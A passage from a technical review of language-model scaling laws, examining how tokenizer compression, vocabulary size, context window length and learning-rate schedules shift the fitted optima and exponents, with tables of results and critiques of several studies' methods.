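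They trained 988 of these latent-tokenized models, with average segments of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bytes. Another 320 models used ordinary subword tokenizers: characters, Llama 3's BPE, SuperBPE, and two versions of Llama 3's tokenizer with 75 or 90 per cent of the vocabulary disabled, which shortens the average token to 4.16 and 3.71 bytes. The models had 50 million to about 7 billion parameters and were trained on 4 billion to 1.1 trillion bytes of English web text, using 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs.

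For each budget and compression rate, Limisiewicz and colleagues used the isoFLOP method to find the best amount of text, B*, in bytes. They then fitted one power law to all the minima:

B* ∝ C^p · T^q

(They call the exponents α and β, letters that already have another meaning in the Chinchilla formula.) The number of tokens is B/T, so compute is about 6N·B/T, where N leaves out the embedding layers and the small encoder and decoder. The best model size and the best ratio of bytes to parameters follow:

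N* ∝ C^(1−p) · T^(1−q)

B*/N* ∝ C^(2p−1) · T^(2q−1)

If p and q are both 0.5, the ratio of bytes to parameters is constant. If q is 1, the ratio of tokens to parameters does not depend on the tokenizer, and researchers can keep counting text in tokens. The fits gave p = 0.475 and q = 0.479 for the latent models, and p = 0.501 and q = 0.446 for the subword models, so q was far from 1 in both families. The best ratio in both was about 60 bytes per parameter.

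A constant number of bytes per parameter means a different number of tokens per parameter for each tokenizer. Sixty bytes is about 13 tokens with Llama 3's BPE, 10 with SuperBPE and 59 with characters. A developer who applied the 13-token rule to a character model would make the model about twice the right size for the budget and train it on about half the right amount of text.

The figure of 60 is less exact than the rule. With the published constants, the formula gives about 44 bytes per parameter for BPE at 10^20 FLOPs and about 70 for the latent models. In the latent models, the best ratio also falls by about a quarter over the study's 400-fold range of compute, because p is below 0.5 (95 per cent interval 0.467 to 0.483). If the trend continued to 10^26 FLOPs, the ratio would fall by about another 40 per cent.

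The fits in *Byte Language Models* (2026) disagree more seriously. The best byte-level models were trained on about 3.2 times as many bytes per parameter as the best subword models, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues' subword law predicts a difference of less than 20 per cent. Different conventions for counting embedding parameters are unlikely to explain this alone, since embeddings add only about a quarter to the parameter count of the best BPE model at 10^20 FLOPs. Both results put the best ratio of bytes to parameters for byte-level models at or above the one for subword models, but how far above is not settled.

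### The best compression rate falls with compute

If longer tokens did nothing except let the model read more text for the same compute, the longest tokens would always win. In practice the loss has a minimum at a middling compression rate. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted the best loss at each budget with

L* = L₀·C^γ + F·[ln(C^δ·T/T₀)]² + E

The first and last terms are the usual power law and floor. The middle term is a penalty that is zero when T = T₀/C^δ and grows as tokens get longer or shorter than that. A positive δ means that the best compression rate falls as compute grows, and at δ = 0 it would stay constant. For subword models δ was 0.129 (95 per cent interval 0.108 to 0.150), so the fitted best rate falls from about 4.1 bytes per token at 10^20 FLOPs to about 2.8 at 2 × 10^21. For latent models δ was only 0.035, and the best rate fell from 3.7 to 3.3 over the same range.

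The lowest losses that the subword models reached, in bits per byte, show the same movement:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Characters | BPE, 90% disabled | BPE, 75% disabled | BPE | SuperBPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.2678 | 1.0819 | 1.0709 | 1.0635 | 1.0682 |
| 10^20 | 1.0519 | 0.9554 | 0.9502 | 0.9461 | 0.9532 |
| 10^21 | 0.9253 | 0.8665 | 0.8658 | 0.8659 | 0.8763 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 0.9027 | 0.8466 | 0.8469 | 0.8479 | 0.8582 |

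Disabling 90 per cent of the BPE vocabulary raises the loss by 0.018 at the smallest budget shown but lowers it by 0.0013 at the largest, where the order of the three BPE versions is completely reversed. The character model's loss is 19 per cent above BPE's at 10^19 FLOPs but only 6 per cent above it at 2 × 10^21, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' single factor would keep the ratio between any two columns the same.

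Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that shorter tokens help large models because the model does more computation for each byte it predicts. Shorter tokens also make the model more expensive to run, since it must process more of them for the same text.

The reversal within the BPE family is weak evidence on its own. The advantage is 0.0013 bits per byte, or about 0.004 nats per token, which is a fifth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues attributed to the random seed. Perhaps 5 per cent more compute would give the same gain. Limisiewicz and colleagues say their claim rests on δ, not on these comparisons, but the formula that supplies δ does not fit the comparisons closely. It predicts that the version with 90 per cent disabled overtakes full BPE at about 10^20 FLOPs, whereas in the runs this happened just above 10^21.

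The formula also cannot hold at the scale of the largest models. The best subword compression rate it predicts falls to one byte per token at about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs and then goes lower, which is impossible for a tokenizer that reads whole bytes. It is safer to conclude only that, within the range of the study, the best compression rate falls slowly from that of an ordinary BPE tokenizer as the compute budget grows. A forecasting test on the latent models supports a small decline. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted three versions of the formula to budgets up to 10^21 FLOPs and predicted the losses at 2 × 10^21. The typical error was 0.026 bits per byte with no compression term, 0.0115 with a fixed best rate, and 0.0086 with a falling rate. Most of the improvement came from including a compression term.

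Independent work also supports the narrowing gap between the character model and BPE. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that byte-level models needed about 7.9 times the compute of BPE models to reach 1.0 bits per byte, but only 2.3 times to reach 0.8. Interpolating between Limisiewicz and colleagues' budgets also gives a factor of 7.9 at 1.0 bits per byte, but the factor is still about six at their largest budget, so the gap narrowed more slowly in their study. A small scaling study would therefore overstate the extra compute that very short tokens need at large scale, though by an uncertain amount.

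### Other languages

The 60 bytes per parameter figure is specific to English. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate sets of latent models on five other languages, each with a budget of 10^20 FLOPs. They compared the results with each language's parity, which is the length of a text in bytes in that language divided by its length in English. Russian has a parity of 2.0, partly because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. They also made an artificial language by inserting a dummy byte between the bytes of English text.

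| Training text | Parity | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62.1 | 3.71 |
| French | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.16 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61.2 | 5.11 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 75.8 | 4.58 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96.3 | 5.67 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 91.1 | 6.97 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 95.5 | 8.09 |

Languages that spread the same information over more bytes tend to need longer tokens and more bytes per parameter. So the byte is a better unit than the token, but not a universal one. Dividing bytes per parameter by parity over-corrects, giving values from 37 for Hindi to 62 for English.

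The dummy bytes also help show how accurate the method is. They add no information, so if they changed only the units, the best ratio would double to 124 bytes per parameter, but it rose only to 91. Some of the shortfall may be real, because the small encoder and decoder have to process twice as many bytes. The rest suggests that the method is too imprecise for differences of 10 or 20 per cent between languages to mean much.

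When Limisiewicz and colleagues trained models on all six languages together, the best ratio was between 69 and 78 bytes per parameter for every language, so a developer of a multilingual model can use one ratio. The best compression rate still varied, from 3.4 bytes per token for English to 6.3 for Hindi. By this measure, the tokenizers of Llama 3 and other popular models are too coarse for English and Arabic and too fine for Vietnamese and Hindi.

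### Do larger models need larger vocabularies?

Two years earlier, Tao and colleagues had given nearly opposite advice. They trained networks of 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters with ten vocabularies from 4,096 to 96,256 tokens. The best number of vocabulary parameters grew with training compute C as C^0.42, and the best number of non-vocabulary parameters as C^0.50. From this they predicted a best vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens for a model of 3 billion parameters and over 200,000 for one of 70 billion, the size at which Llama 2 had used 32,000.

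Their explanation starts from the cost of training on H characters of text with a network of N parameters and width d:

C ≈ 6·(N + V·d)·H·f(V)

A larger vocabulary lowers f(V), the number of tokens per character, but raises V·d, the size of the output layer. In a small network, the output layer holds a large share of the parameters. With a vocabulary of 96,256, Tao and colleagues' smallest network would have 49 million parameters in its output layer and 33 million everywhere else. This share shrinks as the network grows, so a larger vocabulary becomes practical.

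Limisiewicz and colleagues list three differences that could explain the conflict:

- **Cost of the output layer.** Tao and colleagues made tokens shorter by shrinking the vocabulary, which saved compute. In the 2026 study the vocabulary cost almost the same at every compression rate, so a small model gained nothing from shorter tokens.
- **Range of compression.** BPE vocabularies of these sizes give about 3 to 4.5 bytes per token, a range that may lie mostly on one side of the best rate.
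- **Length of the test sequences.** Tao and colleagues tested every model on sequences with the same number of tokens, so a larger vocabulary gave the model more bytes of context. The early bytes of a sequence are the hardest to predict, which would favour long tokens. The 2026 study used 8,192 bytes for every model.

The first difference probably matters most for the trend with scale. Tao and colleagues measured how the best vocabulary size grows as the compute budget can support a larger output layer, whereas Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how the best token length changes when the output layer's compute is fixed, so both results can be true. At 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, Tao and colleagues' law suggests a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, while the 2026 BPE tokenizers with about 13,000, 32,000 and 128,000 active tokens were all within 0.0013 bits per byte of one another. The two studies conflict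 mainly in what they imply for models much larger than those either group trained.

The trend towards larger vocabularies reported by Tao and colleagues also depends on the metric. They compared vocabularies using a unigram-normalised loss instead of bits per byte. This is the model's loss per token minus the loss of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. They justified it by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the 56 data points from the published plot and found that this correlation comes almost entirely from large models scoring better than small ones on both measures. Among models of the same size, it falls to 0.057. In bits per character, the largest vocabulary was the best at every model size.

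Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a units error in Tao and colleagues' released code, which evaluates f at V/1000 instead of V. At a budget of 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, the original fit gives a best vocabulary of 35,000, and the corrected fit gives about 20,000. Optima from 10,000 to 64,000 fit the data almost equally well. The predictions for very large models therefore deserve little weight, although the point about how much compute the output layer uses in small models still holds.

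### One learning rate and one batch size

All 1,308 runs in the 2026 study used a peak learning rate of 4 × 10^-4 and a batch of 2 million bytes. Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the learning rate for each budget. Porian and colleagues had shown that poor optimiser settings can change the slope of a scaling law, so the question is whether they would make this one steeper or shallower.

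The Step Law, which Li and colleagues fitted in 2025 to models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters, gives a rough answer. As Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, quote it, the best settings are

learning rate = 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 · D^0.571

For models with 60 bytes per parameter, these formulas give the following settings. The estimates for the larger budget extrapolate beyond the sizes Li and colleagues used to fit the law.

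| Tokenizer and budget | Best learning rate | Learning rate used | Best batch (tokens) | Batch used (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, 10^19 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| BPE, 10^19 | 0.0013 | 0.0004 | 190,000 | 440,000 |
| Characters, 2 × 10^21 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 1,300,000 | 2,000,000 |
| BPE, 2 × 10^21 | 0.00045 | 0.0004 | 870,000 | 440,000 |

By this estimate, the fixed learning rate suited the BPE model at the largest budget but was about seven times too low for the character model at 10^19 FLOPs, and the batch was about seven times too large for that model. The fixed settings therefore hurt short tokens most on small budgets, and the effect fades as compute grows. Short tokens would then seem to improve with scale even if the best compression rate never changed. Since δ measures this pattern, some of the measured δ may come from tuning.

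The bias should be much smaller within the BPE family. The Step Law's best learning rate for the version with 90 per cent of its vocabulary disabled is only about 11 per cent higher than for full BPE. But the differences in loss within this family are too small to support the argument.

The fixed learning rate could also distort the estimate of 60 bytes per parameter. Smaller models on an isoFLOP curve train on more tokens and need a higher learning rate, so a rate that is too low hurts them more and shifts the apparent optimum towards larger models trained on less text. This would fit with the study's ratio of 13 tokens per parameter being lower than the roughly 20 reported by Hoffmann and colleagues, though nobody has repeated the experiment with tuned settings.

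Tao and colleagues' design has the same weakness. They used one peak learning rate, also 4 × 10^-4, and one batch size, 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so their smallest models trained for about 1,100 steps and their 1.13-billion-parameter models for about 50,000.

### Where the tokenizer enters the formula

Changing the tokenizer mostly acts as a constant factor on D, the amount of training data in tokens. Longer tokens carry more text, so T multiplies D, and the best model size grows roughly as the square root of T at every budget. The allocation exponent, 1 − p, does not change. It is 0.525 for the latent models and 0.499 for the subword ones, and the two intervals overlap. This evidence is limited because the fitted law assumes one compute exponent for all compression rates within each family. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the minima lie close to that law, but they did not report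 a separate exponent for each tokenizer.

The tokenizer must add a term to the loss as well as rescaling D. SuperBPE's tokens are 35 per cent longer than BPE's, so rescaling D alone would save about a quarter of the compute. Instead, SuperBPE needed about one and a half times the compute to match BPE at 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The added term depends on the compression rate and, to a first approximation, behaves like a change in E.

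A further, smaller effect is that the best compression rate drifts, so the addition to the loss varies with compute. The drift could be a real change in how fast the loss falls, or a result of the fixed learning rate and batch size. Across a 200-fold increase in compute, it moved the gap between full BPE and the version with 90 per cent disabled by 0.02 bits per byte. If a forecaster uses one ordinary BPE tokenizer throughout, the fitted curve already includes this drift, but it becomes an error when the large run uses a different tokenizer from the small ones.

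### Vocabulary size in very small models

None of this holds for models with fewer than a few million parameters, where a standard vocabulary can account for more parameters than the rest of the network. A transformer with n layers and width d has about 12·n·d² parameters outside its vocabulary, and its output layer has V·d for a vocabulary of size V. The output layer is therefore about V/(12·n·d) times the size of the rest of the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000, four layers and a width of 128, this ratio is about 8, so nearly nine tenths of the training compute goes into the output layer. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the ratio is 0.03.

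A study at the small end of this range therefore mainly measures the compute used to score the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. That compute becomes a smaller share of the total as the network grows, so a slope fitted to tiny models does not carry over to larger ones. Counting the embedding parameters correctly fixes the compute axis, but the tiny network still does not resemble a scaled-down version of a large one. A small training set also contains few examples of the rarest tokens, so the model learns them poorly.

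Romanyukov and colleagues faced this problem when they tested the Step Law on models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters. They replaced the usual 50,000-token vocabulary with one of 2,048 tokens, trained on the same simple children's stories as the models. In the four-layer example, this would shrink the output layer from eight times as large as the network to a third as large. Tao and colleagues' law gives a similar vocabulary size, about 1,400 tokens, for a network of a million parameters and width 128, though this extrapolates far below their smallest model.

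Romanyukov and colleagues used a smaller vocabulary, so they could not compare their losses with published ones for 50,000-token vocabularies and compared only the best learning rates and batch sizes. They found that the Step Law's learning rate was typically four times too high for their models. Because they changed the tokenizer, the training text and the warmup as well as the model size, their experiment cannot show how much of the fourfold difference comes from size alone.

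## Does the context length change the fitted law?

The context length, or window, is the number of tokens the model can look back on, and the tokenizer determines how much text those tokens hold. A longer window changes which positions the average loss covers, how much compute attention uses, and possibly what the model learns. The evidence so far suggests that the first two changes mostly affect the constants of the fitted law and shift its exponents a little. Few experiments address the third, and none of them includes laws fitted at several windows with every model well tuned.

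### Loss falls along the sequence

A model predicts the first token of a sequence with no earlier text, but by the last token of a 1,024-token sequence it has 1,023 earlier tokens to use, so later tokens are easier to predict. Scaling studies report the average loss over all these positions.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the loss falls as a power law in the position t. With a floor L∞ added, the loss at position t is

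L(t) = L∞ + k·t^(−p)

For p below 1, replacing the sum over positions with an integral gives the average over a window of n tokens:

mean loss ≈ L∞ + k·n^(−p)/(1−p)

With p = 0.5, making the window four times longer halves the second term. If k is 4 nats, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens lowers the average loss from L∞ + 0.25 to L∞ + 0.125, even though the model predicts each of the first 1,024 tokens as well as before. At Chinchilla's scale, this 0.125-nat drop is larger than the gain from ten times the compute.

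The shape of the curve is in dispute. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models*, fitted the loss at each position of 1,024-token sequences with a hyperbola, a₀/(1 + a₁t) + a₂. The hyperbola had an R² above 0.95 for over 99 per cent of their checkpoints, whereas a power law had an R² below 0.75 for over 95 per cent of them. Under the hyperbola the loss levels off sooner, and making the window four times longer removes roughly two thirds of the part of the loss that depends on the window. Converting a loss from one window to another therefore requires measurements by position, not just an assumed exponent.

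A longer window would be a mere offset if it lowered every model's loss by the same amount. But Kaplan and colleagues found larger values of p for larger models. Suppose that p rises by δ for every tenfold increase in model size N. The window term then contains the factor

n^(−δ·log₁₀N) = N^(−δ·log₁₀n)

which is a power law in N whose exponent grows with the logarithm of the window. With δ = 0.03, an eightfold longer window adds 0.027 to that exponent. The true effect on a fit would be smaller, since the window term is only part of the loss, but it is a tilt and not an offset.

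The ranking of two architectures can depend on the context length for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older recurrent design, matched transformers on tokens early in the context and fell behind on later ones. With a very short context, the two would have performed about equally.

### How much data a model needs to use its window

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer a theory of why the window might leave the data exponent alone. They start from two measurable properties of text. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ) when the model sees n previous tokens, and the correlation between two tokens n positions apart fades as n^(−β). (This β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

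A sample of P training tokens has statistical noise of about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation stands out from that noise, so the furthest useful distance is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the remaining loss is the uncertainty at n*, and it falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). The window does not appear in the exponent and matters only once n* approaches it, when more data can no longer increase n*.

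On TinyStories, a set of short synthetic stories, the measured values γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a data exponent of 0.185. On WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Small transformers trained with several context windows followed the predicted slopes over a wide range of dataset sizes, most closely at the longer windows. With the TinyStories values, ten times the data extends the useful distance 3.7 times, and a window twice as long starts to limit the model only at about 3.4 times the data.

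The measured γ was also nearly the same for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks, and it stabilised as the training set grew. This suggests that the tilt described above may grow with model size only until the position exponent p reaches a limit set by the text.

In the tests, models used context from only a few tens of tokens back, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of training tokens and context windows above 100,000 tokens. It also covers only runs in which data, not model size, limits the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the whole loss without subtracting a floor, so their exponents are more comparable to the 0.095 Kaplan and colleagues found for dataset size than to the 0.366 in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

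### Sequence length in image models

Image models give a rough check on the size exponent. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) trained transformers to predict images one token at a time and fitted a separate law for each resolution. An image of R × R pixels takes 3R² tokens, one for each colour value. The study also compressed 64 × 64 images into shorter sequences of learned codes.

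| Image format | Tokens per image | Exponent of reducible loss in model size | Allocation exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 64 × 64, short code | 256 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 64 × 64, long code | 1,024 | 0.14 | 0.70 |

Among the uncompressed images, the size exponent nearly halves as the sequence grows from 192 to 3,072 tokens. But the longer sequences come from sharper images, which contain more detail, so the data changed along with the length. The last two rows are a better comparison because they encode images of the same resolution, although the two codes have different vocabularies. Between those rows, the sequence length quadruples but the size exponent barely changes. The allocation exponent varies by up to 0.11 across the rows, without a consistent direction.

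Henighan and colleagues also found that very small models deviated from the trend on video and higher-resolution images. They suspected that this was because the context length was close to the models' parameter count. A study that includes tiny models should therefore check that no model's context length approaches its parameter count.

### The compute that 6ND leaves out

The size of the attention term that C = 6ND omits depends on the window. For a network with l layers of width d and a window of n tokens, Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at

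2N + 2·l·n·d operations per token

Since N is about 12·l·d², the second term divided by the first is n/(12d), so attention takes as much compute as everything else when the window is 12 times the width. Kaplan and colleagues left the term out because most of their models were far wider than about 85, a twelfth of their 1,024-token window. They warned that their compute scalings might not hold for windows beyond 12 times the width. A 16,384-token window is longer than that for every network narrower than about 1,365.

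Multiplying by three for the backward pass gives a fuller estimate of training compute:

C = 6·D·(N + l·n·d)

The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how this changes the best split of a compute budget between model size and training tokens. The table assumes 10^20 FLOPs, networks 40 times as wide as they are deep, and a context length that affects only the compute per training token.

| Window (tokens) | Best model size | Best training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
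|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ignored | 850 million | 19.5 billion | 23 |
| 2,048 | 850 million | 17.5 billion | 21 |
| 8,192 | 820 million | 13.7 billion | 17 |
| 16,384 | 770 million | 10.8 billion | 14 |

Lengthening the context window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens shrinks the best model by 9 per cent and its training text by 38 per cent. The model shrinks less because attention compute grows more slowly than the parameter count. Doubling N at a fixed shape raises attention compute by only about 60 per cent, so compute per token grows more slowly with model size than 6ND implies.

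The exponents change less. At 10^20 FLOPs and a window of 16,384, the local allocation exponent is 0.53 instead of 0.51, and the loss exponent is 0.195 instead of 0.178. Both move back towards their usual values as networks get wider and attention takes a smaller share of the compute. Porian and colleagues also found that adding the attention term hardly changed their exponents. A fit that ignores attention at long windows still forecasts compute incorrectly, since a small model may use twice what the study recorded.

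### Smaller transformers at longer windows

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of compute per token directly by comparing transformers with xLSTM, a recurrent network in which it does not grow with the context window. Their 672 runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and training compute of 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, including attention. For part of the study, they repeated the isoFLOP experiment at context lengths of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

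As the context window grew, the best transformer became much smaller and trained on far fewer tokens, while the best xLSTM shrank only slightly and trained on slightly more tokens. The xLSTM is a useful control because it is recurrent: it had the same windows and training text, but its compute per token did not rise with the window. This is good evidence that attention compute caused the shift in the transformers.

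With a main context window of 8,192 tokens, Beck and colleagues also found a typical exponent for transformers, a = 0.575. Porian and colleagues found 0.571 before they tuned the optimiser for each model size. Beck and colleagues had not fully tuned their optimiser either, because of the expense.

They describe the fall in transformer size as significant, which suggests a drop of more than the 9 per cent in the table above. Their training recipe may have added to the fall. Every run had a 750-step warmup and a final 1,000-step cool-down, whatever its length. By the refitted formula, these fixed stages would take up over a quarter of a compute-optimal run at 10^19 FLOPs, and a longer window leaves even fewer steps. This favours smaller models, as the fixed warmup of 2020 did.

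The losses at the three windows are not comparable because Beck and colleagues packed whole documents into each sequence and padded the gaps, so a longer window let in longer documents and changed the mix of text. Researchers have found that context length does not change the relation between a model's losses on two different texts, but this does not make losses at different context lengths interchangeable.

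### When a longer window makes a model worse

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* that a longer context window can hurt a model trained on the same number of tokens, which differences in measurement and compute alone would not explain. They trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, keeping only books of at least 65,536 tokens so that long windows would contain continuous text. They trained seven versions of each model size, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens and the same initial weights, random seed and optimiser settings.

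Performance rose with context length and then fell. It peaked at about 2,048 tokens on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on multiple-choice questions answered without reference text. The loss on a group of language-modelling tests was lowest at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was similar at all four model sizes.

Their explanation is that a model can predict a token either from knowledge stored in its weights or from information earlier in the sequence. If the sequence already contains the answer, storing it in the weights does less to reduce the loss. In support of this, as the window grew, the gradients increased in the attention layers, which fetch information from the context, relative to the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored facts. A separate fine-tuning experiment varied the relevance of the context while keeping its length fixed. Models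 trained with more relevant documents did better when helpful documents came with the test question, and worse when none did.

Kaplan and colleagues found an earlier sign of the same trade-off in their 2020 scaling study. Modest-sized models trained with an 8-token window could beat the study's largest 1,024-token models on very early tokens, since they could devote all their capacity to those tokens.

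Three features of the design limit what a forecaster can take from the result.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained every run on the same number of tokens, so the long-window runs used more compute. For networks 40 times as wide as they are deep, a run with a 32,768-token window would need about three times the compute of one with a 512-token window at 750 million parameters, and about seven times at 20 million. This favours long windows. With equal compute, the long-window models would train on less text, and the best window would probably be shorter still.

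All context windows shared one set of hyperparameters. The batch stayed at about a million tokens, so it held 2,048 sequences at the shortest window and 32 at the longest. The best learning rate may well differ between those cases, so poor tuning could explain some of the decline. In a control that kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context, both the rise and the fall disappeared. The number of sequences alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, but the best learning rate could still differ for models that do use distant text.

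The evaluation tests supplied no context beyond the task itself, so they could not reward a model for using a long document. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what such tests miss. It compares the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a 4,000-token window, with versions whose window was extended by brief fine-tuning. On a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks with prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the original model scored 0.82 and a version extended to 128,000 tokens scored 0.78. At 8,000 tokens, the original scored zero and the extended version 0.66. A forecaster interested in long inputs would therefore choose a different window from one interested in short questions.

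Scaling laws usually describe loss on held-out text similar to the training text, cut into windows of the training length. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured loss on other benchmarks, so their minimum at 8,192 tokens may not be where a fitted law would place it. They did not fit a law, and their largest model had 750 million parameters.

The optimum is similar at every model size, which suggests that a poorly chosen window raises the loss of small and large models by about the same amount. That would add an offset to the fitted law without changing the allocation exponent. But every run used the same 10 billion tokens. If the useful distance grows with the amount of data, as Cagnetta and colleagues argue, a fixed long window could hurt the short runs of a scaling study but not the long ones. The fitted loss would then fall too steeply with data, and the forecast for a large run would be too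 optimistic.

### Familiar exponents at a context of 100

The best evidence that exponents do not depend on long contexts comes from the two-layer transformers of Barkeshli and colleagues, which saw at most 100 tokens. Attention compute was negligible in these networks, at about 13 per cent of the rest in the narrowest and under 1 per cent in the widest, so the experiment largely removes the effect of cost. Fitting the Chinchilla formula with all parameters counted gave these values:

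| Constant | Two layers, context 100 | Chinchilla data, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E (nats) | 2.80 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent α | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Data exponent β | 0.503 | 0.367 |
| Loss exponent αβ/(α+β) | 0.212 | 0.178 |

The floor is almost a nat higher. A short window should raise it, though the shallow networks and the different text and tokenizer must account for some of the gap. The size exponent is nearly the same. The data exponent, 0.503, is clearly higher, but it falls within the range of about 0.3 to 0.6 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for β when they fitted the Chinchilla runs one model size at a time.

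The allocation exponent depends on how one extracts it. Putting the fitted α and β into β/(α+β) gives 0.58. Barkeshli and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to interpolate the losses and used it to find the best model sizes. This gave nearly equal growth in model size and data, with an exponent of about 0.48. The two methods therefore differ by 0.1 on the same runs, five times the shift that attention compute causes in the example above.

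These results show that a model can produce the usual scaling exponents without long contexts, but not whether changing the window affects those exponents, because Barkeshli and colleagues did not vary the window by itself. Another set of their runs on natural language used a context of 50 and gave a size exponent of about 0.5 and an allocation exponent of 0.42. But those runs also used a batch about a tenth as large and a different rule for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with network width. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute the change in exponents to that rule, but their data cannot separate its effect from that of halving the window.

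## Does the learning-rate schedule change the fitted law?

Unlike the tokenizer and the context window, which change what the loss averages over, the learning-rate schedule changes only how well the model has learned by the time researchers measure the loss. In the experiments so far, the schedule has hardly affected the best model size for a given compute budget. But it changes the loss by amounts that matter more to a forecast as compute grows.

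### Constant, cosine and warmup-stable-decay

Most schedules begin with a warmup and differ in what follows. A constant schedule keeps the peak rate to the end. A cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave. If the decay lasts T steps and ends at a fraction m of the peak, the rate at step t is

rate(t) = peak × [(1 + m)/2 + (1 − m)/2 · cos(πt/T)]

When cosine decay ends at the usual 10 per cent of the peak learning rate, the rate is still 91 per cent of its peak a fifth of the way through the run and 55 per cent at the halfway point. The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) holds the peak rate for most of the run and cuts it sharply in a final phase, often the last 10 to 20 per cent of the steps. With WSD, the developer doesn't have to fix the length of the run in advance.

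Decaying the learning rate lowers the loss because each update follows a noisy gradient estimated from a single batch of text. Large steps make fast progress but keep pushing the weights away from their best values, while smaller steps let them settle. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a model with 2.4 billion parameters. Before the decay, the weights changed a lot at each step and the loss barely fell, but during the decay the weights changed less and the loss fell faster.

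Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, worked out the effect in a model simple enough to solve. (They are not the group behind the Step Law.) In kernel regression the model learns only the weights on a fixed set of features. With N features, D training examples and a constant rate, the loss is, up to constant factors,

loss − E ≈ N^(−sq) + (γD)^(−s) + γσ²

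Here γ is the learning rate divided by the batch size, σ² is the noise in the training labels, and s and q describe the difficulty of the task and how quickly the features lose importance. The first term is the error due to the model's finite size. The second is the error from what the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks as the summed learning rate grows. The third is the noise from the updates, which neither a larger model nor more data reduces.

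Decaying the learning rate at the end of the run removes most of the third term. However, *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a lower rate slows both learning and the fading of noise from earlier steps. This favours keeping the rate high for most of the run and cutting it late.

### The 2020 scan

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the choice of schedule was "mostly irrelevant", but their conditions narrow that claim considerably. The summed learning rate must be large enough, and the schedule must include a warmup and a final decay to almost zero.

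Kaplan and colleagues described the schedule as unimportant for runs trained to convergence, based on a scan of schedules on one model with 3 million parameters. None of these schedules decayed the learning rate to zero, because they had found that doing so tended to give a fixed improvement near the end of training. The scan therefore left out the part of the schedule that matters most. The loss also varied by about 0.05 from run to run, so smaller differences would not have shown up without repeated runs. They acknowledged that they had not tried higher learning rates for shorter runs, which are the ones that matter for a compute-optimal law.

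Later measurements suggest how much the scan could have missed. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) cut the learning rate to 30 per cent of its peak after 8,000 steps. The loss gradually fell to 0.09 below that of a constant-rate run with the same summed learning rate. Porian and colleagues' results indirectly give a similar difference. Their 108-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.53 after 2.1 billion tokens with a tuned constant rate, and 3.44 after about as many tokens with cosine decay and untuned settings.

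The exact shape of the decay matters less. The best schedule Luo and colleagues found beat cosine by a little over 0.02. They could measure a gap that small because three runs of a 25-million-parameter model with different random seeds varied by only about 0.001. The 2020 scan was too noisy to detect a gap of that size.

### Why the loss moves and the best model size does not

When Porian and colleagues gave each run its own cosine decay, the allocation exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. The lowest loss at each compute budget changed more. Unlike the shorter warmup and the tuned optimiser, cosine decay helped more as compute grew, and it appeared to make the loss fall faster with compute.

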